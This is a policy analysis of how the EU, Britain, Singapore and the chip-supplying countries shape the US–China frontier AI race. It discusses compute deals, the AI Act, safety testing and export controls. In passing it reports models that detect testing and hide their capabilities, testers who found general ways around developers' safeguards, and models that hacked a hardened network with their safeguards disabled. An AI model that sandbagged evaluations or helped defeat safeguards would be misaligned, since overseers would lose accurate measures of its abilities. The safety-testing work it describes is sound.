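The move from America to Europe is also smaller than it sounds, because American companies would own or rent much of the new capacity. They could use it to serve their customers, which would free computers in America for training. China's loss would be real but small. The result would probably be a slightly longer American lead over China, and the formal models give conflicting results on whether that would make the race safer.

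European companies that buy American models can also help fund the frontier race, whether Europe follows the scenario's recommendations or Caudron's. In May 2026, according to AI Frontiers, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent computing capacity. A developer that spends this much on compute can use European subscription income to buy more of it. Caudron prefers open-weight models for most work, and these bring American developers much less revenue. But the best ones are Chinese, so his plan would give Chinese developers more users and influence, which the US government would notice.

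The EU has a plan for at least the computers it would need to build frontier models. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin on November 13 that Europe was planning seven AI gigafactories, large computing centres for developing advanced models. She expected them to attract around €30 billion (about $33 billion). At the rate of spending in Anthropic's contract with xAI, that sum would last a little over two years.

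The plan has also had trouble getting started. AI Frontiers wrote in June that the EU had scaled it down, and *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on the morning of the meeting, described it as stalling. Negele thinks the companies behind the gigafactories have little reason to build much, because they do not develop AI themselves. Kaltheuner objects that the EU has focused on machines for training models and neglected the everyday demand that would keep European computing companies in business.

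American developers have little reason to fear a rival with this budget. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, another team makes the leaders less careful only if it has some chance of winning. A European developer could still become a good follower and put the same commercial pressure on American companies as Chinese developers do. But those companies already face several Chinese followers, so one more would add only a little pressure.

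A much larger effort could be different. In Dublin, von der Leyen said that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider technological independence, which is close to Leicht's estimate of what a group of democracies would have to spend over four years to build frontier models together. If Europe raised that money and spent it all on frontier models, the Americans might start to see a third contender, and the simple model would then predict less caution from everyone. No EU leader has proposed this, and von der Leyen had yet to present a plan for financing her broader goal.

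Kaltheuner's alternative has received less attention. She wants governments to buy AI only on terms that let them switch supplier easily, to create demand for open-weight models, and to stop cloud companies from tying customers to particular products. If this worked, the leading developer would earn less from its lead, which weakens one motive for racing. But it could also have the opposite effect, because customers who can switch easily will move to whichever model is newest. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether buyers choose mainly by price or by performance. According to AI Frontiers, many companies already prefer cheaper Chinese models to the best American ones, so price may matter more.

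### The AI Act as Europe's specialised role

The EU legally requires companies that build the most capable models to evaluate them. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that none of the other nineteen places such a binding duty on developers. Across the whole sample, only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its strictest duties for developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Developers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the models from theft. These duties took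 effect in August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. In serious cases, the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

In principle, this kind of rule could slow a race. If two rival developers have to run the same tests before they can sell in a market of 450 million people, neither can get ahead by skipping them. The tests delay both developers without putting either behind the other.

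Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments about whether the Act changes what companies do outside Europe. One is that it will have less effect there than the EU's data-protection law, which led many companies to rebuild their systems and use the new ones everywhere. AI developers can instead sell an identical model worldwide and write the extra documents only for Europe. The other argument is that the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself. Since training a separate model for Europe would cost too much, a company that signs the code ends up following it everywhere.

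The second argument looks stronger for frontier models. If a company trains a model to be less able to help with a biological weapon, it cannot limit that change to France. But filters that sit between the model and the user are easier to vary by country, and Anthropic relies heavily on such filters for Fable 5.

A change that the Act caused is harder to find. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, and the code includes many of the same measures. When Anthropic described how it tested Fable 5's safeguards, it named the American government and the British AI Security Institute, but no EU body. Then an American order led it to retrain a filter within about two weeks. The US government had no detailed law for this purpose, but it had an export-control power that could stop the product everywhere at once, whereas the Commission can only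 stop sales in Europe.

Juijn worries that even this power will fade. The Act relies on American companies wanting to keep their European customers, he told Science|Business, but if compute becomes scarce, they will have more customers than they can serve and may not mind losing some. He thinks Europe needs data centres partly so that it can enforce its own law. Weiler fears that attracting American data centres will instead lead Europe to weaken the standards that give it a say. Both could happen if a government relaxes its rules to attract the investment, then gains bargaining power when it has fewer rules left to defend.

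Another gap in the Act is that it applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. The leading developers use unreleased models in their own research, which could determine who reaches superintelligence first. A company that keeps its best model for internal use in California largely escapes the rules. It also escapes them if it releases a model in Europe six months late, because by then competitors have moved on to newer models.

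### Fear of falling behind

The AI race has visibly affected EU regulation, which has had a less visible effect on the race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. He writes mainly about the United States and China, but he also describes American pressure on allies to deregulate. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. Two months later, the Commission published an action plan to make Europe a global leader in AI.

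In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by up to sixteen months. These rules are separate from the duties on frontier developers. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht sees the repeated delays as a sign of a larger failure. He thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that attempts by middle powers to restrain them through domestic law never achieved much and now do harm. He thinks these countries should regulate how people use AI instead.

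Abiri finds that the Regulation Sacrifice fails by its own standards, partly because no lead lasts. The gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a few months of extra speed brought little advantage. The trade-off is even worse for Europe, which has no lead to protect, and postponing the rules on recruitment software does not give Mistral more chips or cheaper electricity.

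Since June, European leaders have worried that American companies or the American government might leave Europe without the best models, which gives EU regulators a reason to avoid conflict. ENISA was still waiting for access to Mythos 5 in August, when the Commission's power to fine Anthropic was due to begin. The EU was therefore seeking a favour from a company it was also supposed to regulate, though there is no evidence that the Commission was more lenient as a result.

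The Dublin meeting was the first at which EU leaders discussed AI in depth, and it had the same mixture of aims. They were due to hear from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, on Europe's place in the industry and from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on safety, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). Afterwards António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, called for faster adoption, less dependence on foreign technology and more investment. He also stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said the leaders would return to the subject in February 2027. The investment plans included specific sums, but the published accounts of the safety discussion report no new commitment that would change how American or Chinese developers work.

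## The United Kingdom and Singapore: specialising in AI safety

Britain and Singapore have tried to make AI safer by building expertise that developers in any country can use, and neither has a law like the EU's AI Act. A country can do this without a frontier developer of its own, because a hundred or so specialists can test a model that cost billions of dollars to build. The two countries' work has exposed weaknesses in several frontier models and kept American and Chinese researchers talking to each other. There is much less evidence that it has slowed anyone down, and Britain's work depends on access that the American government can interrupt.

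### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, around the time of its Bletchley Park AI summit. The institute grew out of a taskforce that had started that year with £100 million, and by 2025 its budget was about £66 million a year. Anthropic pays xAI as much as that annual budget for roughly two days of compute. Britain's AI minister said in a speech that the institute had over a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The institute says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

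In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons rather than bias or free speech. On the same day Britain signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Later that year the United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, interprets the American change as a shift towards beating China. The British change was milder, since the institute kept studying how people might lose control of AI, but it brought the institute closer to American priorities.

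The institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to evaluate their models, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. These agreements often give it access to a model before its public release. But the institute cannot block a release, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to demand a model.

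In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted American systems to be secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

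The US government relented after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. Seventeen days is still a long time in AI testing, as the institute later needed only four days to run its hardest hacking test on a new OpenAI model.

A British law could require companies to hand over their models, but it might not have helped in September. A company facing both a British demand and an American request would probably side with the American government, as Anthropic did in June when it switched off Fable 5 for everyone. Narayan promised laws "wherever necessary", but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that British ministers want an international agreement first.

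### The Zero Energy test

The institute published that hacking test on December 1, 2026. It uses a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into without human help. Unlike earlier British ranges, the new one, called Zero Energy, has no deliberate weakness for models to find. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

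| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." As recently as April, the best result on an easier range, The Last Ones, was 3 successes in 10 attempts, by Claude Mythos Preview.

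The test measures what the models can do when nobody is trying to stop them. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the testers switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

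The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI released it about a week later, rating its hacking ability "Critical" on the company's own scale. That rating is for models that can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The British results supported the rating, but OpenAI had already reached the same view. It had stepped up testing of its safeguards in August, after its own early results for GPT-6 Astra. Nothing in the public record suggests that the British test delayed the release or changed its terms.

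Network defenders probably learned the most from the test. When the results came out, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. But other governments can also read that a model can break into a hardened network for $168, which is both a danger to them and a capability their own intelligence services would like to have.

### Few releases have waited for outside testers

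Developers have often changed their models' safeguards in response to outside testing. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described what they had done after British and American government teams attacked their models. Anthropic had restructured part of its defences because the testers found a general way around them. OpenAI had received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses from the British institute, and within one working day it had fixed a set of flaws that the American testers found in ChatGPT Agent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release.

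Documented delays are much rarer, and there is no well-documented case of a British finding that made a company postpone a release. The clearest case of outside testing that kept a frontier model from its users is the June withdrawal of Fable 5, but the testers worked for Amazon and the model was already on sale.

Testing could still have delayed a release without the public knowing, because companies choose their release dates privately and would have little reason to announce that they spent two extra weeks fixing a flaw. The known cases suggest, however, that testing mostly leads to quick repairs, which make models safer but take so little time that they hardly affect the pace of the race.

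### Singapore brings both sides together

Singapore has concentrated on applying AI and hosting foreign companies' research. Low (2025) notes in *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly* that the country is badly placed to compete in chips or data centres because its population is small and its hot climate makes computing expensive. It has instead become a neutral hub, where Google and Meta run research centres alongside Alibaba and Huawei.

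On April 26, 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss what safety research the world needed most. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an update that followed a second meeting in May 2026, adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse.

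Much of this research would help any developer. For example, models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then hide what they can do, so every developer needs tests that still work. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies and countries often have a common interest in such research, at least where it does not involve sensitive intellectual property, and that sharing it has "little to no competitive cost".

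The consensus's 2026 contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, a mix found in few other documents on AI. A research academy under China's industry ministry also took part, as did the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. But the list includes nobody from the US government's testing centre, or from DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose open-weight models have caused most of the alarm in Washington. The consensus also commits no one to anything, and its contributors can agree that a test is important without being able to promise that their employers will run it.

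Singapore also helps governments test models together through an international network of safety institutes. In an exercise led by Singapore and Japan, the institutes tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. In July 2025 they tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of personal data, and Britain led on hacking. The main benefit is a common method, because two laboratories can easily get different scores from the same model if they set up a test differently. Any agreement between the United States and China would need methods that both trusted. However, China does not belong to the network, so Singapore discusses research with Chinese scientists but tests models mostly with America's partners.

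Neutrality has not spared Singapore from suspicion, since it is one of the five countries named in the American chip rule of November 2026.

### Whether cheaper safety slows the race

Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each have a new model ready. Thorough testing takes eight weeks and cuts the chance of a serious accident from 12% to 2%. An accident would cost the developer $3 billion, so testing saves it an average of $300 million. But each week of testing costs it $50 million in sales if its rival is already selling a new model, or $30 million if the rival is testing too.

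| | Sales lost if the rival skips testing | Sales lost if the rival tests | Accident costs avoided by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-week tests | $400m | $240m | $300m |
| Four-week tests | $200m | $120m | $300m |
| Four-week tests and a shared filter | $200m | $120m | $150m |

With eight-week tests, each developer will test only if it expects the other to do so. If Halvia's state laboratory publishes a method that halves the time, testing becomes worthwhile for each developer whatever its rival does, and the chance of an accident at each company falls to 2%. This is the best case for specialising in safety, because shortening the delay from safety work can make both sides careful even if neither trusts the other.

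Then the laboratory publishes a filter that blocks dangerous requests. It halves the chance of an accident, to 6% for an untested model and 1% for a tested one. Testing now saves only $150 million (5% of $3 billion), so each developer is again willing to test only if the other does. If they don't trust each other, both skip testing, and the chance of an accident at each company rises from 2% to 6%. Stafford and colleagues also found this offsetting effect, in which developers take more risk with a safer product, in their model. If neither developer had been going to test anyway, the filter would have been purely beneficial, cutting the risk from 12% to 6%.

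These numbers are invented, but something similar seems to have happened with GPT-6 Astra. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's "Critical" classification required extra safeguards before release. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of attempts that succeeded fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. On Zero Energy, though, Astra broke in on every completed run, while Sol never did. If a successful attempt on Astra can do more than five times as much harm as one on Sol, the public is at greater risk than before. The better safeguards also made it possible to release a much more dangerous model. Defenders gained a better tool too, so the overall effect is hard to judge.

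Earlier safety research had bigger consequences. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used it to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which started much of the present commercial race. Paul Christiano, who led the research, has argued that it sped up AI only modestly, because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. He may be right, but even a modest effect makes it difficult to claim that safety research doesn't affect competition.

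Bengio and colleagues write that doubts about safety are holding back adoption, and that progress on the reliability of AI agents is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". This is a good argument for persuading companies to fund the research. It also means that successful research will bring developers more customers, and so more money for compute.

The type of research therefore matters. Faster tests lower the safety tax, while filters and more reliable agents can make an early release more tempting. Research that reveals a danger encourages caution, as in the RAND model. On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a letter describing such a danger. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant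 limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

This research helps little if developers ignore it. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent accidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to adopt them. Britain and Singapore can do little to strengthen those incentives or hold developers accountable.

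### Whether Britain has a separate role

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the British institute could be an "honest broker" because it does not belong to either AI superpower. They want it to work on verification, or ways to check whether a country or company is keeping a promise about AI. This could be Britain's most valuable contribution, since rivals can pause only if each knows what the other is doing.

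China has reasons to doubt that Britain would be neutral. The British institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart. In April Liz Kendall, then the responsible minister, announced plans to work with other middle powers on AI security, but assured Washington that this would not weaken a "deep, close and enduring relationship", ARY News reported. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain also supplies many of the researchers who build one of the world's leading models.

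Britain also wants American investment. During President Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in the country, much of it in data centres. Like data centres in the EU, these projects can help frontier developers expand. Britain's efforts to become more independent are much smaller. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the plan at £1.1 billion. The government's Sovereign AI unit works like a venture capital firm, according to the Bennett School (2026), and has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company founded by Google's parent.

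Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies for middle powers: specialise, align with a great power, share resources with each other, or hedge. Britain is trying to specialise in safety while aligning with the United States. These strategies are compatible as long as Washington wants British testing. In September it briefly did not, and the promised investment did not prevent the interruption. There is no sign that the institute has softened its findings to protect the investment. The larger problem is that the investment gives British ministers more to lose from a quarrel with Washington, so they are less likely to insist on access or criticise American companies for going too fast.

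Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help other middle powers cooperate. Cooperation would make Britain less dependent on American goodwill only if the group had something to bargain with, and an institute that needs American models to do its work gives the group little leverage.

Britain's best opportunity to bring the United States and China together is its presidency of the G20 in 2027, since both are members. Burnham has proposed a Manchester Compact, which EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) says would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. If the checks were compulsory and applied equally in the United States and China, they could slow both without favouring either. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency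 this way but warns that Britain needs the support of both great powers. Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI safety in November, and they now have their own dialogue on AI, so they do not need Britain to meet.

In March, Chatham House (2026) called international coordination on AI close to impossible for the time being because the United States and China put national advantage first. It advised governments to prepare for a crisis that might make coordination possible. Britain's tests and Singapore's list of research priorities could be useful then, because governments would need methods that American and Chinese scientists already understood.

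## The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea: supplying the chip industry

Every American frontier AI developer depends on chip firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Few countries outside the United States and China could do as much to slow the race. So far these three have held back only China, largely under American pressure, while selling the American side nearly everything their factories can produce. Most proposals for using their leverage aim to win them access to frontier models rather than to slow the race.

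### How the three countries make an AI chip

An AI chip starts as part of a silicon disc called a wafer, on which a factory builds billions of transistors layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine uses light to project a tiny pattern onto the wafer. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on a chip and the less electricity each calculation takes.

The Dutch company ASML sells two main kinds of lithography machine. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. A factory can print some very fine patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch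 PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). In DUV it competes with two smaller Japanese suppliers, Nikon and Canon.

Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make chips that other companies design, including AI processors for Nvidia and Google. The research firm TrendForce estimated TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue at about 70% in the second quarter of 2025, with Samsung second at 7%. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is higher, usually estimated at around 90%. The company also does much of the delicate work of joining processors to their memory.

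That memory comes mainly from South Korea. An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can deliver data to it, so it would be idle much of the time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this idle time by stacking memory chips, connecting them with thousands of vertical wires and placing the stack beside the processor. According to Counterpoint Research, the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supplied 62% and 17% of HBM in the second quarter of 2025, and the American company Micron supplied 21%. Samsung was gaining ground by the end of that year.

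### The same firms speed up one side and hold back the other

ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Most of this growth came from the AI boom. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so developers will buy almost any extra output the suppliers can produce. Each new EUV machine at TSMC therefore speeds up the race a little. The shortage also gives the suppliers leverage, because a developer that lost one could not simply order from another.

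All three economies now limit what China can buy. In November 2024 TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, on American orders, after one of its chips turned up in a processor from the Chinese company Huawei. In June 2025 Taiwan's government put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on its own export-control list. American rules of December 2024 restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including sales by South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, because their factories use American technology.

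### Dutch export limits since 2019

The Dutch limits began with an EUV machine that SMIC ordered from ASML in 2018. The Dutch government first granted ASML an export licence, but let it lapse in 2019 after the first Trump administration lobbied against the sale. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

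China could still buy DUV machines. After the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, it pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict equipment exports too, and from September 2023 ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its most advanced DUV models. ASML already held some licences for deliveries that year, but the Dutch government partly revoked them just before they expired. In September 2024 the government extended the licence requirement to two older DUV models. The United States was already restricting those models under its own rules, so the change mainly returned the licensing decision to the Dutch government. In April 2025 the government extended the requirement again to some equipment for measuring and inspecting chips.

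Congress may take the next step. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they refused, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The ban on servicing would hurt most, because Chinese factories already have many DUV machines, which need repairs, software updates and trained operators. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk.

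The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the US bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times citing Reuters, reports that he would ask Washington not to enforce the law if it passed, and would consider countermeasures with the EU. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wanted allies to agree on export limits.

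On December 8 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included a version of the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, told Shepardson and Freifeld (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026) that lawmakers had softened the measure. It would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that companies can currently export to China. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

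The Dutch government objects most strongly to the United States making its export decisions for it. It wants to stay free to make its own, including letting ASML keep selling to China and servicing machines there. If it keeps that freedom, Chinese chipmakers will have better equipment than they would if the United States decided.

### Whether the limits slowed China

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He has an interest in saying so, but there is some evidence for his claim. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government reportedly wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more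 realistic.

There is also good evidence that the limits slowed China. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre-class main chip, which SMIC had made with DUV machines. The chip surprised many American officials, but TSMC had reached that class five years earlier. SMIC might have closed much of the gap if the EUV machine it ordered in 2018 had arrived.

The large American lead in compute fits this account, but American limits on Nvidia's exports also kept compute out of China, so it is impossible to say how much the Dutch limits contributed. ASML's sales are also an ambiguous measure. China's share rose from around 14% in 2022 to more than a third in 2024, probably in part because Chinese factories stocked up before the rules tightened. Quell gives an expected share of about 20% for 2026, but part of that fall must come from booming sales elsewhere.

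The export limits could have both slowed China and pushed it to develop its own EUV machines, with the two effects coming at different times. Chinese factories lost access to EUV machines in 2019, while a Chinese replacement may not produce useful chips until around 2030. If the decisive part of the AI race happens before then, the delay matters more than the push to develop a replacement. If it happens later, the limits may have created a second supplier that neither the Dutch nor the US government can control. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2019, though, so it would probably have tried to build such a machine eventually even without the limits.

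Slowing China also does not necessarily slow the race. A wide lead in compute could have let American developers be more careful, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But American officials treat the lead as something to extend, and each American company's closest rival is usually another American company.

### What a one-year halt in growth would cost a developer

According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, or about 26% a quarter. That rate can be used to estimate what a developer would lose if the suppliers kept selling chips but stopped increasing their output for a year.

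Suppose a developer buys chips equal to one million H100s in a quarter. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of compute. An order this large is possible, since You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips at two million such units in the third quarter of 2026. If the developer's purchases grow with the market, it buys 7.4 million units over the next four quarters (1.26 million, 1.59 million, 2 million and 2.52 million). If its purchases stay at one million a quarter, it buys 4 million.

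The developer also has its older chips. If its purchases have always grown at this rate and it has kept every chip, it starts with about 4.8 million units. Growth then resumes at the old rate after the year's halt:

| | Compute without a halt | Compute with a halt | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.8 million | 4.8 million | 100% |
| After one year | 12.2 million | 8.8 million | 72% |
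| After two years | 30.8 million | 16.2 million | 53% |
| After three years | 77.6 million | 34.8 million | 45% |

The loss keeps growing after the halt ends, because later growth starts from a lower level, but the delay can never exceed a year. The developer is about seven months late in reaching the 12.2 million units it would have had after one year, and about ten months late in reaching the 30.8 million. If suppliers instead sold no chips at all for a year, the developer would immediately be a full year behind.

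These figures would understate the harm from the shortage if demand continued to rise. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for AI-generated text and code appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer short of chips would have to turn away customers or use less compute for training. It might also cut safety tests, which need compute too.

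Other improvements would partly offset the halt. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, largely because newer chips handle this work better. If new designs kept arriving during the halt, a developer could still run many more agents on the same amount of raw compute. Better training methods would also help.

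The halt's effect on the race depends on which developers lose compute. If all of them lost the same share, their ranking would stay the same and each would have several more months to work on safety. But China makes some of its own chips. If the halt affected only the United States, the American advantage in compute would fall from about 7:1 to about 5:1 after one year and to less than 4:1 after two. An American government that wants to stay ahead would strongly oppose such a halt.

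ASML could not quickly cause this halt by itself. If it stopped delivering machines, TSMC would keep using the ones it has and could move production from phone chips to AI chips. TSMC or the Korean memory makers could cut output much faster, but they would lose their best customers.

### Proposals to trade chips for access

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, October 2026) argues that the right strategy for a middle power depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap ones. Together, these two factors give four scenarios.

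In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Huge amounts of compute bring huge gains, developers learn to stop others from copying their models, and the United States pulls away from China. Washington then has the power and the motive to ration its best models, as it briefly did in June. The other scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Their names suggest that some countries would also have to worry about getting the best models if progress were slower but the gap stayed large, and that if the gap were small, using AI well would matter more than obtaining a particular model.

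Winter-Levy considers leverage at supply-chain chokepoints useful in almost every scenario, and most useful in Chokepoint World, where AI threatens middle powers most. That seems right for a government trying to secure access. But the United States would also be racing hardest in that scenario, and a supplier that uses its leverage to get better models has no reason to deliver fewer chips. Late 2026 does not fit neatly into any of the four scenarios. Progress is fast, but open-weight models trail the best models by more in hacking than on general tests, so a government worried about cyber defence may already benefit more from access to the best models than one that mainly wants help with paperwork.

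Some countries also don't know what bargaining power they have. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy documents from around the world and found that a third of the elements in the AI supply chain appear in none of them.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a more confrontational plan. Forethought thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence first, which could leave every other country economically and militarily helpless. But it argues that the United States needs its allies' help to beat China, so the allies should supply chips in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Allied companies would pay the same prices as American ones, and allied armed forces would get comparable access.

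Under the plan, the allies would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if Washington refused. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would currently discuss. Later, the allies would also demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could destroy the computers if the United States broke the deal once it had superintelligence. They would also ask for superintelligence that refuses to help any country crush them.

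A pause in AI development is a small part of this plan. Forethought says the allies should ask for one if the United States seems close to total dominance, but it thinks the United States might refuse and regards a pause as a stopgap anyway. Much of the plan would speed up the race in the meantime. Forethought advises middle powers to host data centres, adopt frontier AI widely and perhaps invest billions or even trillions of dollars in the leading companies. It does list pressure for a slowdown among the possible benefits of stronger middle powers, and extreme competition among the possible drawbacks.

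Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that the positions Europe, Japan and South Korea hold in the chip industry "should not be treated as instruments of pressure", because that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It recommends that these countries instead build bargaining power in industrial AI, which runs robots, power grids, railways and hospital equipment. They have good engineers and decades of factory data, and American companies have a weaker hold on industrial AI than on chatbots.

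China is a harder competitor in this field. It accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings advises the coalition to concentrate on systems where buyers care who controls the software, rather than compete on price. A railway operator, for example, may refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it is. Governments would be the first customers, promising to buy from one another's companies. EU public authorities alone spend around €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services.

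Caffarra's warning about European captivity applies to another version of this strategy, in which European industry builds on American frontier models because Europe has none of its own. Brookings's approach would avoid part of the problem by using open-weight models where they are good enough and making it easy to change suppliers. But its leading example, the Japanese project Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still need American permission for its compute and would add to Nvidia's sales.

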